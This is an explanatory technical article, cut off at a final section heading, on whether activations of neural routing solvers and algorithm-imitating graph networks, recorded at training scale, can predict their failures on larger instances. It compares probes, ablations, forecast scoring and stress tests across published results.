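# Can a learned policy's internal representations predict where it fails beyond its training scale?

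## Policies trained at one scale and the tools for looking inside them

A learned policy is a neural network that carries out a task by choosing one action after another, such as the next city on a delivery route. Its training scale is the limited range of input sizes used to train it. Users often want to run the same network on larger inputs. A policy that keeps its performance on these inputs shows size generalisation, which many policies lack. Researchers can record the numbers a policy computes internally for a given input, called activations (also representations or embeddings). The question is whether activations recorded only at the training scale can predict where the policy will fail beyond it.

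Route planning and graph algorithms are good for studying this question because an experimenter can make the input as large as desired and can usually score the answer reliably.

### Two routing problems

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest closed tour that visits each of n cities once, given the distance between every pair. Random instances usually place the cities uniformly at random in a unit square. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in polynomial time. However, the exact solver Concorde can certify optimal tours for instances of up to tens of thousands of cities, which experimenters can use as a baseline.

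The optimality gap is the percentage by which a policy's tour length L exceeds the best known length L*, or 100 × (L − L*) / L*. For example, if a solver's tours on random 50-city instances average 5.80 and the optimal average is 5.70, its gap is about 1.8%.

The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds a depot, a demand for each customer and a limit on what a vehicle can carry. The solver must divide the customers into routes that start and end at the depot, keep the total demand on each route within the limit, and minimise the total distance. Reference solutions for larger instances usually come from strong heuristics and are not proven optimal, so a solver can beat the reference and have a slightly negative gap.

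Size is also less simple in the CVRP than in the TSP, because a larger instance differs from a smaller one in several ways at once. *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) uses random training instances in which demands range from 1 to 9 and vehicle capacity rises from 30 at 20 customers to 50 at 100 customers. A full vehicle therefore serves about six customers on average in the small instances and about ten in the large ones, and the number of routes also grows.

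### Building a route one city at a time

The solvers discussed here are constructive: they start from one city and append others until none is left. For an instance s and a tour π, the policy assigns the probability

$$p(\pi \mid s) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(\pi_t \mid s, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_{t-1})$$

At each step the network scores every unvisited city and converts the scores into probabilities. A mask rules out cities already on the tour. Under greedy decoding the solver always takes the most probable city and never revises that choice.

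Most of the computation inside these networks is softmax attention, which lets each city's embedding draw on the embeddings of the others. Learned matrices turn the embedding of city i into three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of city j for city i, its weight, and the result for city i are then

$$u_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{u_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{u_{im}}}, \qquad h'_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

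where d_k is the length of the key vector. The weights are positive and add up to one, so attention divides a fixed total among however many cities there are. A layer runs several such computations, called heads, side by side, and a small feed-forward network then processes each city separately. The same softmax, applied to the final scores of the unvisited cities, gives the probabilities for the next step.

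### Three solvers: AM, POMO and LEHD

The Attention Model (AM) of Kool and colleagues has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder passes all the cities through three attention layers once per instance and produces an embedding of 128 numbers for each city, which stays fixed as the tour grows. At each step, the much lighter decoder combines the average of all the embeddings with those of the current city and the first city, uses the result as a query over the city embeddings, and scores the candidates for the next city.

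AM learns by reinforcement learning and needs no solved examples. The training procedure, REINFORCE, samples a tour, measures its length L(π), and adjusts the weights along the gradient

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(L(\pi) - b(s))\, \nabla \log p(\pi \mid s)\big]$$

Here b(s) is a baseline, which in AM is the length of the greedy tour from the best version of the policy so far. Descending this gradient makes a tour's choices more likely if the tour was shorter than the baseline and less likely if it was longer.

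*POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) keeps AM's network design but changes the training. A closed tour can start at any city, so POMO builds one tour from each of many starting cities and uses their average length as the shared baseline. The commonly used version has six encoder layers. At test time, POMO can also solve eight flipped or rotated copies of the instance from every starting city and keep the best result, so for 100 cities it chooses among 800 tours.

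Published numbers for POMO may be for the policy alone or for the policy plus that search. To study the policy alone, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) ran it with a single greedy tour and measured a gap of 0.85% on uniform 100-city instances (*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*). Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured 0.134% at the same size with the eight copies (*Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder*).

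Luo and colleagues proposed LEHD ("light encoder and heavy decoder"), a solver that reverses the allocation of layers. Its encoder has one attention layer and its decoder has six. At every step, the decoder runs the starting city, the current city and the unvisited cities through all six layers, so each decision uses embeddings recomputed for the remaining problem.

Repeating this work at every step takes too much memory for practical reinforcement learning, so LEHD trains on one million 100-city instances with optimal tours from Concorde. Any unbroken stretch of an optimal tour is itself an optimal path between its two ends, so the training procedure cuts out random stretches of 4 to 100 cities and teaches the network to reproduce them. LEHD therefore trains on a range of sizes, whereas the encoders of the 100-city versions of AM and POMO always process exactly 100 cities.

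| | AM | POMO | LEHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 3 layers, run once | 6 layers, run once | 1 layer, run once |
| Decoder | 1 light layer over fixed embeddings | 1 light layer over fixed embeddings | 6 layers that re-encode the remaining cities at each step |
| Training signal | Tour length against a greedy tour | Tour length against the average over many starts | Optimal tours |
| Problem sizes during 100-city training | 100 | 100 | 4 to 100 |
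| Gap on uniform 100-city instances, one greedy tour (Askari and colleagues) | 4.35% | 0.85% | 0.57% |

LEHD does better than the other two on large instances, but it differs from them in more than one way, so this result alone does not show which difference is responsible. Luo and colleagues trained POMO on solved examples too, and it still did poorly on large instances. This suggests that the decoder, more than the training signal, explains LEHD's advantage.

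### Networks that imitate graph algorithms

A second family of networks learns to reproduce textbook algorithms on graphs using message passing. Each node holds an embedding. In each layer, the node collects messages from its neighbours, combines them with an order-independent operation (such as a sum, maximum or minimum), and uses the result to update its embedding.

The resemblance to an algorithm is clearest for Bellman-Ford, which finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node. Each node v keeps an estimate d of its distance and repeatedly replaces it with the best offer from its neighbours. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, set this step beside one layer of a network that combines messages by taking their minimum:

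$$\text{Bellman-Ford:} \quad d_v^{(\ell+1)} = \min_{u \in N(v)} \big\{ d_u^{(\ell)} + w_{uv} \big\}$$

$$\text{Network layer:} \quad h_v^{(\ell+1)} = f_{\text{up}}\Big( h_v^{(\ell)},\ \min_{u \in N(v)} f_{\text{agg}}\big(h_u^{(\ell)}, w_{uv}\big) \Big)$$

Here N(v) is the set of neighbours of v and w is the weight of an edge. Suppose one neighbour has an estimate of 3 and an edge of weight 4, and another has an estimate of 5 and an edge of weight 1. The sums are 7 and 6, so the new estimate is 6, the smaller of the two. If training turns f_agg into addition and f_up into a function that passes the minimum on, the layer carries out this step exactly on a graph with any number of nodes. Researchers call this match between a network and an algorithm "algorithmic alignment", and it is their main reason to expect good size generalisation from these networks.

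He and colleagues trained a network of this kind on graphs of at most 6 nodes and tested it on graphs of up to 200. The network had two layers, and the test counted only nodes within two edges of the source. The graphs therefore grew more than thirtyfold, but the paths the network had to handle got no longer. A claim about training scale for graph algorithms has to specify a quantity, such as the number of nodes or the path length.

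*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard test bed, CLRS-30. It is built from 30 algorithms in the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, covering sorting, searching, dynamic programming, graphs, strings and geometry. The benchmark represents every input as a graph; a list to be sorted becomes one node per element. An encoder turns the input into embeddings, a message-passing "processor" updates them once per step of the algorithm, and a decoder reads out the answer. The training data also contain hints, which are the intermediate states of the real algorithm, such as pointer positions after each pass of insertion sort.

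The benchmark trains networks on inputs of 16 nodes and tests them on inputs of 64. It leaves out NP-hard problems, so exact answers are available for large inputs. In the standard set-up, the number of hints determines how many steps the network runs on the larger input, which makes that part of the task easier than it would be in use.

### Why a larger input runs but can go wrong

The formulas above work for any number of cities or nodes, because the same matrices apply to every city and extra cities only add terms to the sums. A policy trained on 100 cities will therefore run on 1,000, and the mask ensures that it returns a valid tour. But Kool and colleagues found that tour quality fell as the test size moved away from the training size.

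One reason is that cities in a square of fixed area get closer together as their number grows. Kool and colleagues report optimal tours with an average length of 3.84 for 20 cities and 7.76 for 100, so the average leg shrinks from 0.19 to 0.08. Weights fitted to the longer distances then have to distinguish between much shorter ones.

Softmax also gives a high-scoring city less attention as the number of cities grows, even if the scores stay the same. If one city scores 5 points above the others, which all have equal scores, it receives about 60% of the attention among 100 cities but only 13% among 1,000. Graph networks have a related problem when they combine messages, since a sum tends to grow with the number of neighbours while a maximum need not. Veličković and colleagues tried both in their message-passing network and found the sum worse on every task.

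Luo and colleagues suggest a further cause, specific to heavy encoders. AM and POMO compute one fixed embedding per city and reuse it for every later decision. With more cities there are more relationships to represent, and the encoder may have learned features that suit only its training size. LEHD's design follows from this reasoning, but LEHD is still at risk because, in a 1,000-city tour, roughly the first 900 decisions involve more remaining cities than the decoder ever processed in training.

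### Four tools for examining activations

A **probe** is a simple model, usually linear, trained to read a given property from activations. In *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) joined the embeddings of the current city and a candidate city and fitted a linear regression to predict the distance between the two cities. Distance is not a linear function of coordinates, and the regression fails on the embeddings that enter the first attention layer. If it succeeds on a later layer, the layers in between have made distance easier to read. This inference requires a simple probe. When Zhang and colleagues also gave the regression the products of the two embeddings, it recovered much of the distance information even from the input embeddings, because it was doing part of the calculation itself.

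**Sparse autoencoder.** A probe can only look for a property that somebody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a few active features out of a large dictionary, and the researcher then works out what the features respond to. In the version that Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, attached to a 100-city solver, an embedding x passes through

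$$z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b, \qquad z_{\text{sparse}} = \text{TopK}(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\, z_{\text{sparse}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. The dictionary had four times as many features as the embedding had dimensions, and at most a tenth of them could be active for any one city. One feature responded to cities on the outer boundary of the map. Narad and colleagues describe this evidence as primarily correlational because they did not test whether the solver uses the feature to choose a route.

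**Ablation.** Ablation tests whether a network uses part of an activation by removing that part and measuring how the output changes. When Zhang and colleagues set dimensions 31 and 97 of the 128 in LEHD's last layer to zero, the gap on 100-city instances rose from 0.57% to 60.43%. Removing two other dimensions, chosen because they also looked important, raised it only to 0.62%. Removing 31 or 97 alone did little damage (gaps of 0.90% and 1.80%), so testing components one at a time can miss a pair in which each can partly replace the other. Zero may also be a value the network never normally produces, so Askari and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces the embedding of the current or starting city with the average embedding over many instances.

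**Patching** replaces an activation with one taken from elsewhere, usually from another input. This gives the network specific wrong information, whereas ablation only removes information. Askari and colleagues took the replacement from the same instance. Partway through a tour, they overwrote the starting city's embedding with that of a city already visited, left everything else unchanged, and recorded how the probability of the next city and the order of the remaining route changed. They chose some replacement cities in a different direction from the original start and others in a similar direction but at a different distance, so they could separate the effects of direction and distance.

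## Stating the forecast so that it can be scored

Probes and ablations produce findings about a policy at its training scale. To turn a finding into a forecast, researchers have to state what it implies for larger inputs, precisely enough that running the policy on those inputs could prove the forecast wrong. A testable forecast might be that, with greedy decoding on uniform random instances, this solver's mean optimality gap will first exceed 5% between 150 and 250 cities. "This solver will struggle on large maps" is too vague, because almost any result would fit it.

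### What the forecast predicts

The forecast in that example is a breakdown size, the smallest input size at which performance falls below a stated threshold. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines the same kind of quantity for language models. Its "horizon length" is the first step at which the share of error-free runs drops below a threshold, normally 50%. The forecaster has to set the threshold in advance. If a solver's gap passed 5% at 200 cities and 20% at 800, someone who chose the threshold afterwards could make a forecast of either size look correct.

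Someone choosing between several policies may only need their ranking at the new size. In routing, a ranking is also easier to check than a breakdown size, because two solvers can be compared by their tour lengths on the same instances, whereas measuring an optimality gap also requires a reference solution.

A forecast can also concern a single instance. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a language model's answer to one input is correct. A routing solver always returns a valid tour, so failure on a single map has to be defined, for example as a gap above 10%. A method can correctly predict that a solver's gap will average 12% at 500 cities without being able to predict which maps the solver will handle badly.

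### What the forecaster may look at

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, sort evaluation methods by the test data they need: labelled data, unlabelled data or none. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025) divides its field in the same way. Applied to a routing solver trained on 100 cities, the division looks like this:

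| Seen from the new scale | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Forecast | "The mean gap will pass 5% before 250 cities." |
| Inputs and activations, but no scores | Prediction from unlabelled data; a monitor if it runs alongside the policy | "The tour for this 500-city map will probably be poor." |
| Inputs, activations and scores | Diagnosis | "The gap grew at 500 cities because attention spread too thinly." |

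Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) formally define the strictest case in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. Their "marker" is a function that takes a network's parameters and its in-distribution data and returns one number. They borrow the medical distinction between diagnosis, which identifies a present condition, and prognosis, which forecasts a future risk.

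Huang and colleagues' method belongs in the middle row of the table. It learns from in-distribution examples with known answers, but it also uses the model's activations on the new input. It is useful for deciding whether to trust an answer, but it cannot make a prediction before the new input exists.

Even a strict forecast needs a rule that links the measurement to failure, and that rule usually comes from other networks whose failures are already known. Chou and colleagues found their rule by training many networks on a small image dataset and testing them on new classes. They then applied it to publicly available networks they had not trained. Using a rule from other networks is legitimate as long as it wasn't chosen using the results of the networks being judged. A researcher who tries fifty measurements against a solver's 1,000-city results and reports the best match has made a diagnosis,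 even if every activation came from 100-city maps.

### Choosing a score

For a breakdown size, the natural error is a ratio. With a predicted size n̂ and an observed size n*, the error is

$$E = \left|\log_2 \frac{\hat{n}}{n^*}\right|$$

Predicting 400 cities when the solver breaks down at 200 gives an error of 1, and so does predicting 2,000 when it breaks down at 1,000. A plain difference would count the second mistake as five times worse. If the solver still works at the largest size tested, we know only that its breakdown size is larger, and the score has to allow for this.

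For rankings, the usual score is Spearman's rank correlation. If d_i is the difference between the predicted and actual rank of policy i, then for n policies without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation (ρ) is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a fully reversed one. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *ODP-Bench* why they prefer it to R², the share of variance that a straight line accounts for. In one case, R² was 0.88 although the predicted scores were in nearly the reverse order of the true accuracies (ρ = −0.91). In another, a few very poor models raised R² to 0.91 although ρ was only 0.48.

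The choice of models also affects the score. Yu and colleagues report that earlier studies often compared models of a single architecture and mostly found correlations above 0.95. In their benchmark, they tested ten methods that predict performance from unlabelled data, using 1,444 trained models of different architectures and 29 shifted datasets. Every method failed on many of the datasets.

Predictions about single instances are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random failure a higher risk score than a random success. Huang and colleagues asked a language model whether an item's price lay within a given range, then changed the currency symbol. The model's own confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.63, and their best method using the model's internals reached 0.86. The model answered 91% of the altered questions correctly, but they built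 the test set from equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This balancing does not affect AUROC, but it lowers the number of false alarms because the set contains fewer right answers that a detector could wrongly flag.

### How rare failures produce false alarms

Suppose a policy runs on 1,000 instances and fails on 5% of them. A detector catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the successes.

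- Of the 50 failures, it flags 45.
- Of the 950 successes, it flags 95.
- It raises 140 alarms, and 45 of them, or 32%, are right.

A robot that stopped at every alarm would therefore stop needlessly about two times in three. If half the instances were failures, as in a balanced test set, the same detector would raise 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, and 90% of its alarms would be right. In general, with failure rate π, detection rate r and false-alarm rate f, the share of correct alarms is

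$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

For at least half of its alarms to be correct at a 5% failure rate, this detector would have to flag fewer than 4.8% of the successes. By the same formula, as inputs grow and failures become more common, the share of correct alarms rises even if the detector gets no better at telling good tours from bad ones. A report on a detector should therefore give the failure rate at each size along with the detection and false-alarm rates.

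### Baselines that an internal signal must beat

**Input size.** Longer tasks offer more chances for error, which already gives a forecast without any look inside the network. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the policy never recovers from an error, Sinha and colleagues show that the success rate falls to s after about

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5 this is 69 steps, and with p = 0.999 it is 693. They tested the assumption by giving language models a dictionary of words and numbers and asking them to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B, a model with near-perfect accuracy on the first step, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn was dropping as the task went on, partly because earlier mistakes in the conversation made new ones more likely.

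*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) gives each step its own error rate. If h_k is the chance of an error at step k when all earlier steps were correct, the chance of completing K steps correctly is the product of the terms (1 − h_k) from k = 1 to K. With a constant rate h, this is (1 − h)^K. If the rate rises with k, the chance of success falls faster. An internal signal is informative if it forecasts that rise. If it predicts no better than a constant h estimated at the training scale, it adds no information beyond the step count. The formula fits routing only loosely, because a bad choice makes a tour longer but not invalid.

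Map size can also inflate a detector's score. If a policy fails on 5% of 100-city maps and 60% of 1,000-city maps, a detector that only counts cities reaches an AUROC of 0.81 on an equal mix of the two sizes, but 0.5 within either size. Scoring each size separately removes this effect.

**Training-scale accuracy.** Chou and colleagues compared two sets of trained weights for each of several image-network architectures. The second set was always more accurate on the original dataset, and they tried to predict which set would do better on nine other datasets. They measured how tightly each network packed its representations of each class and treated tighter packing as a warning sign. Choosing the weights with looser packing was right in 73% of 126 comparisons, while choosing the weights more accurate on the original dataset was right in 37%.

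The result is less decisive than it looks, because the markers favoured the first set of weights for 13 of the 14 architectures in those comparisons. According to the published figures, always choosing the first set would have been right in 85 of the 126 cases, or 67%. Nobody would have had a reason to adopt that rule beforehand, but its success rate shows that the comparison was a weak test of whether the markers can tell one architecture from another.

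When the new images were corrupted versions of the original ones, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor. A larger map is arguably more like a corrupted image than a set of new classes, because the task stays the same. So the gap at 100 cities may be hard to beat as a predictor of the gap at 1,000.

The way a network was trained can predict a good deal about its failures before anyone records an activation. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) tests transformers throughout training on texts longer than those they trained on. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, performance peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Without it, the peak came at 44,000 steps and the score on a long-text benchmark was 55% higher. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) adds that results often depend strongly on the learning rate and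 the random initial weights. A fair comparison therefore includes the training settings in the baseline and tests several training runs of each design.

### Why three solvers are too few

Three solvers are too few for a strong test of whether an internal measurement predicts how policies rank at larger scale. If a researcher uses a measurement taken inside AM, POMO and LEHD at 100 cities to predict their order at 1,000, a random ordering would be right one time in six. Of 100 unrelated measurements, about 17 would be expected to give the correct order by luck. With ten policies, the chance that a random ordering is correct falls to about one in 3.6 million. Running the three solvers on thousands of maps makes their measured gaps more precise, but it still leaves only three policies to rank.

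The solvers also differ in several ways, so an internal quantity that sets LEHD apart could reflect its decoder, its training signal or its range of training sizes. LEHD already ranks first on the simplest baseline, the gap at 100 cities. Liang and colleagues have the same difficulty with the two networks they compare. They warn that each name refers to a whole combination of model and training, and that these combinations differ in normalisation and masking, among other things. To isolate one internal difference, an experimenter needs many policies that vary in one respect at a time, including copies that differ only in their random seed.

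### Judging interpretations by their predictions

Researchers usually test an interpretation by intervening on the network, for example by ablation. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) propose also testing whether the interpretation can predict what the model will do on inputs it has not yet received. They compare this goal to engineering tolerances, which specify the conditions under which an instrument may fail.

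On this view, a measurement can be useful without being a cause. Li and colleagues point to genetics, where correlational studies can link red hair to painkiller tolerance. In their own experiments, some attention patterns predicted a rule even though they worked against it. Huang and colleagues put more weight on causes, arguing that a feature can reliably predict a model's behaviour under changed inputs only if the model uses it to produce its answers.

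Size forecasts are at risk under both positions, because a by-product of training might track failure in one family of solvers but not in another, and a mechanism that matters at 100 cities might stop working at 1,000. Testing the forecast on policies that weren't used to develop it can check for either problem. Such a test is demanding. Li and colleagues used simple tasks with known candidate rules and trained hundreds of models, and a user with one solver has neither advantage. In their study, training settings alone also predicted better than the internal measurements did, except when the test models came from settings the predictor had never seen.

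Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an interpretation can serve as an evaluation only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. They rate attention analysis as failing all three, but Li and colleagues used attention patterns to make successful predictions. This disagreement suggests that a method's predictive value depends heavily on whether its user commits to a specific prediction. Lee and colleagues also ask for that commitment when they say that a claim about the "geometry" of activations has to name one quantity, because different quantities imply different failures.

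They also show why data from the training distribution may not be enough to choose between interpretations. Suppose a translation model has a neuron that leads it to use masculine forms, and every doctor in its training data is a man. The neuron could represent "doctor" or "male", and the training data fit both. Similarly, if a solver is trained only on 100-city maps, those maps can't distinguish a feature that tracks the number of cities left to visit from one that tracks the fraction left. On a 1,000-city map with 100 cities left, the first feature would have the value it had at the start of a training tour, and the second would have the value it had near the end.

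## Running the policy on larger and harder instances

The direct alternative to forecasting failures is to run the policy on larger, harder or differently arranged inputs and score the results. This stress test takes four steps for a routing solver.

1. Build a ladder of sizes. Start at the training size and go up by a roughly constant factor, for example to 200, 500 and 1,000 cities, while keeping everything else the same.
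2. At each size, change the layout of the cities, for example from uniform to clustered.
3. Search for hard cases, meaning single instances on which the policy does much worse than its average.
4. Score the tours against a reference solver and report the gap separately for each size and layout.

### The ladder of sizes

Some early solvers failed at the first increase in size. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?*, tested DACT, a solver that starts from a complete tour and repeatedly edits it. After training on 50-city maps, DACT had a mean gap of 27.53% at 100 cities, compared with 0.66% for a copy trained at 100. POMO worsened far less in the same comparison, with a gap of 0.67% when trained at 50 cities and 0.13% when trained at 100.

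Later solvers hold up over a wider range. Askari and colleagues ran AM, POMO, LEHD and the newer L2C-Insert on uniform maps of up to 1,000 cities. L2C-Insert can insert each new city anywhere in the partial tour. They also retrained some solvers on clustered maps. All the gaps below come from a single greedy tour.

| Solver | 100 cities | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2C-Insert | 0.46% | 0.94% | 2.19% | 4.51% |
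| LEHD | 0.57% | 0.88% | 1.62% | 3.21% |
| LEHD, retrained on clusters | 0.85% | 1.02% | 1.36% | 1.76% |
| POMO | 0.85% | 4.22% | 34.01% | 51.84% |
| POMO, retrained on clusters | 3.18% | 7.83% | 24.56% | 36.95% |
| AM | 4.35% | 8.18% | 20.95% | 34.82% |

The solvers' ranking changes as the maps grow. POMO is far better than AM at 100 cities and far worse at 500. LEHD retrained on clusters is worse than ordinary LEHD at 100 uniform cities, but at 1,000 its gap is little more than half as large. The rank correlation with the order at 1,000 cities is 0.41 for the order at 100, 0.60 for the order at 200 and 1 for the order at 500. This comparison covers only six policies, several of which share an architecture, but the gap at 100 cities was clearly a weak predictor of the ranking at 1,000.

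POMO and AM also did worse on maps smaller than those they were trained on, with gaps of 5.27% and 8.20% respectively on 20-city maps.

Outside routing, two recent studies report policies that still worked on instances 5 to 10 times larger than those they were trained on. *Scalable Deep Unfolding of Conic Optimizers* (Oshin, Ghosh and Theodorou, 2026) trained small networks to set the parameters of COSMO, an iterative solver for convex optimisation problems. Without retraining, the networks made COSMO 2 to 5 times faster on instances up to 10 times larger. This is easier than building a tour, because COSMO computes the solution and the network only sets its parameters.

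*Learning to Place Guards by Reinforcement* (Ševerdija, Maltar and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that chooses corners of a polygon from which guards should together see the whole interior. The test polygons had up to about five times as many corners as those in training. On the polygons beyond the training range, 85% of the policy's solutions covered at least 95% of the area. A small classifier that read the policy's activations and revised its choices raised that share to 98.7%, but the revised solutions used more guards.

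### Extrapolating from the lower rungs

A user who can test only up to 500 cities might extrapolate to 1,000. Luo and colleagues published gaps for LEHD of 0.577%, 0.859%, 1.560% and 3.168% at 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 cities, so the last figure can serve as a check. A power law, g(n) = a·n^b, through the points at 200 and 500 cities gives

$$b = \frac{\ln(1.560/0.859)}{\ln(500/200)} \approx 0.65, \qquad g(1000) = 1.560 \times 2^{0.65} \approx 2.4\%$$

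The measured gap of 3.17% is nearly a third higher. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference. These figures come from 128 maps for each size above 100 cities, but Luo and colleagues measured almost the same gap, 3.09%, on 1,000 maps.

The power law fails because its exponent is not constant. It is 0.57 between 100 and 200 cities, 0.65 between 200 and 500, and 1.02 between 500 and 1,000. A straight line through the same two points predicts 2.7% and an exponential predicts 4.2%, but two measurements cannot show which curve is right.

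With a 3% threshold, the power law predicts breakdown at about 1,370 cities, while interpolation between the measured gaps puts it near 950. The error in breakdown size is about 0.5 on the logarithmic scale introduced earlier, or half a doubling.

For other solvers, the same rule can err in the opposite direction. Applied to the gaps that Askari and colleagues measured at 200 and 500 cities, it predicts a gap at 1,000 cities of 43% for AM (measured 35%) and 165% for POMO (measured 52%). It comes close for L2C-Insert (predicted 4.2%, measured 4.5%) and for LEHD retrained on clusters (predicted 1.7%, measured 1.8%). In this small sample, the rule underestimated the gap for solvers whose gaps were still small and overestimated it for those whose gaps were already large. It ranked all six solvers correctly, but their gaps at 500 cities already gave the same ranking.

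### Changing the layout of the cities

Real cities are rarely spread uniformly, so a test that changes only the number of cities misses an important source of failure. *RL4CO*, a software library by Berto, Hua and colleagues (2025), makes other layouts easy to produce. It includes generators for clusters and Gaussian mixtures and accepts custom ones.

Askari and colleagues took solvers trained on uniform 100-city maps and ran them on 500 cities in seven layouts. Some of the layouts are deformed uniform maps. An explosion pushes cities outward and leaves a hole, an implosion pulls them together, and an expansion pushes them away from a line. Each cell gives the optimality gap, then the share of violations of "hull order", a check explained below.

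| Layout, 500 cities | AM | POMO | LEHD | L2C-Insert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20.95% / 0.96% | 34.01% / 16.34% | 1.62% / 15.26% | 2.19% / 15.50% |
| Clustered | 51.78% / 25.04% | 43.54% / 59.50% | 5.41% / 47.98% | 5.58% / 41.06% |
| Mixed | 21.33% / 1.04% | 35.67% / 34.04% | 2.30% / 19.46% | 2.89% / 19.62% |
| Grid | 21.14% / 0.10% | 26.94% / 8.88% | 1.77% / 19.22% | 2.29% / 17.86% |
| Explosion | 18.78% / 0.52% | 33.14% / 3.16% | 2.05% / 5.46% | 2.16% / 7.26% |
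| Implosion | 34.14% / 1.36% | 32.98% / 16.46% | 3.80% / 35.60% | 4.30% / 34.22% |
| Expansion | 18.27% / 0.00% | 34.72% / 1.72% | 2.72% / 3.52% | 2.29% / 3.46% |

All four solvers did worst on clustered maps. LEHD's gap on maps of 500 uniformly distributed cities was 1.62%. Clustering the cities raised it to 5.41%, while doubling the number of cities and keeping the layout uniform raised it only to 3.21%. A forecast based on size alone would therefore miss the larger effect. Size and layout also combine in practice. On TSPLIB, a standard collection of instances from real applications, Luo and colleagues found that LEHD's greedy gap rose from 2.3% on maps of 100 to 200 cities to 11.3% on maps of more than 1,000.

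The layout results also show how hard it is to change only one thing. All four solvers had smaller gaps on expansion maps with 200 cities than on those with 100; LEHD's fell from 5.16% to 1.52%. The maps at the two sizes probably differed in some other way, such as how strongly the generator deformed them, since doubling the size is unlikely to have made the task easier for every solver. Anyone looking for a trend across sizes should first check that the generator's settings have the same effect at every size.

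### Checking a tour without a reference solution

The convex hull of a set of cities is the outline that a rubber band stretched around them would take. An optimal tour with straight-line distances visits the cities at the corners of this outline in their cyclic order around the hull, although it may visit inner cities between them.

This is because a tour that breaks this order must cross itself. Suppose A, B, C and D lie in that order around the hull but the tour visits them in the order A, C, B, D. The part of the tour from A to C divides the area inside the hull in two, with B and D on opposite sides, so the part from B to D must cross it.

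Any such crossing can be removed to give a shorter tour. Let the tour travel along a leg from p to q and later along a leg from r to s, and let the two legs cross at x. Replace them with legs from p to r and from q to s, and reverse the stretch between q and r. By the triangle inequality,

$$|pr| + |qs| < |px| + |xr| + |qx| + |xs| = |pq| + |rs|$$

A violation of hull order therefore proves that a tour is not optimal, even if nobody knows the optimal length. This makes the check useful on maps too large for an exact solver.

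A solver with few hull violations can still produce poor tours. Of the four solvers compared, AM had the fewest violations in all seven layouts, and none on expansion maps, but its gap was never below 18%. LEHD had a gap of only 1.62% on uniform maps but violated hull order on 15% of them. One reason is that AM and POMO tend to sweep around the map in a fixed direction, which can keep the outer cities in order even when the rest of the tour is poor.

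Counting crossings works better as a rough measure of tour quality. On uniform 500-city maps, the average tour had 0.75 crossings for LEHD, 1.18 for L2C-Insert, 4.75 for AM and 50.44 for POMO, which is also their order by gap. The two orders also agreed in four of the other six layouts. They disagreed on clustered and implosion maps, where POMO had more crossings than AM but shorter tours. Neither check applies to travel times on real roads, which need not follow straight-line geometry.

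### Searching for hard cases

Average scores on random instances can hide a failure that such instances rarely trigger. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from CLRS-30, the benchmark of textbook algorithms. The task is to find a graph's bridges, which are the edges whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two. The paper's best model was trained on 16-node graphs and scored over 98% on the benchmark's 64-node test graphs.

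Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that the bridges in those test graphs were mostly on chains hanging off the main part of the graph, so they built 1,000 pairs of graphs, each with two densely connected communities. In the first graph, a single edge joined the communities, which made it a bridge. In the second, they added another edge between the communities, so the first edge was no longer a bridge. The model got both graphs right in only 7 pairs, or 0.7%. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs, and a model that always gave the same answer for both graphs would succeed on none.

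They designed this test by hand after looking at the data. For a routing solver, a tester could automate the search. The program would start from a random map, move a few cities, keep the change if the gap grows, and repeat. The tester could filter the maps by crossings first, which takes little compute, and score only the most promising ones with a reference solver. This search can find bad instances and show what they look like, but it cannot estimate how often users will encounter them, so its results should stay out of the averages from the ladder.

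### Choosing the reference solver

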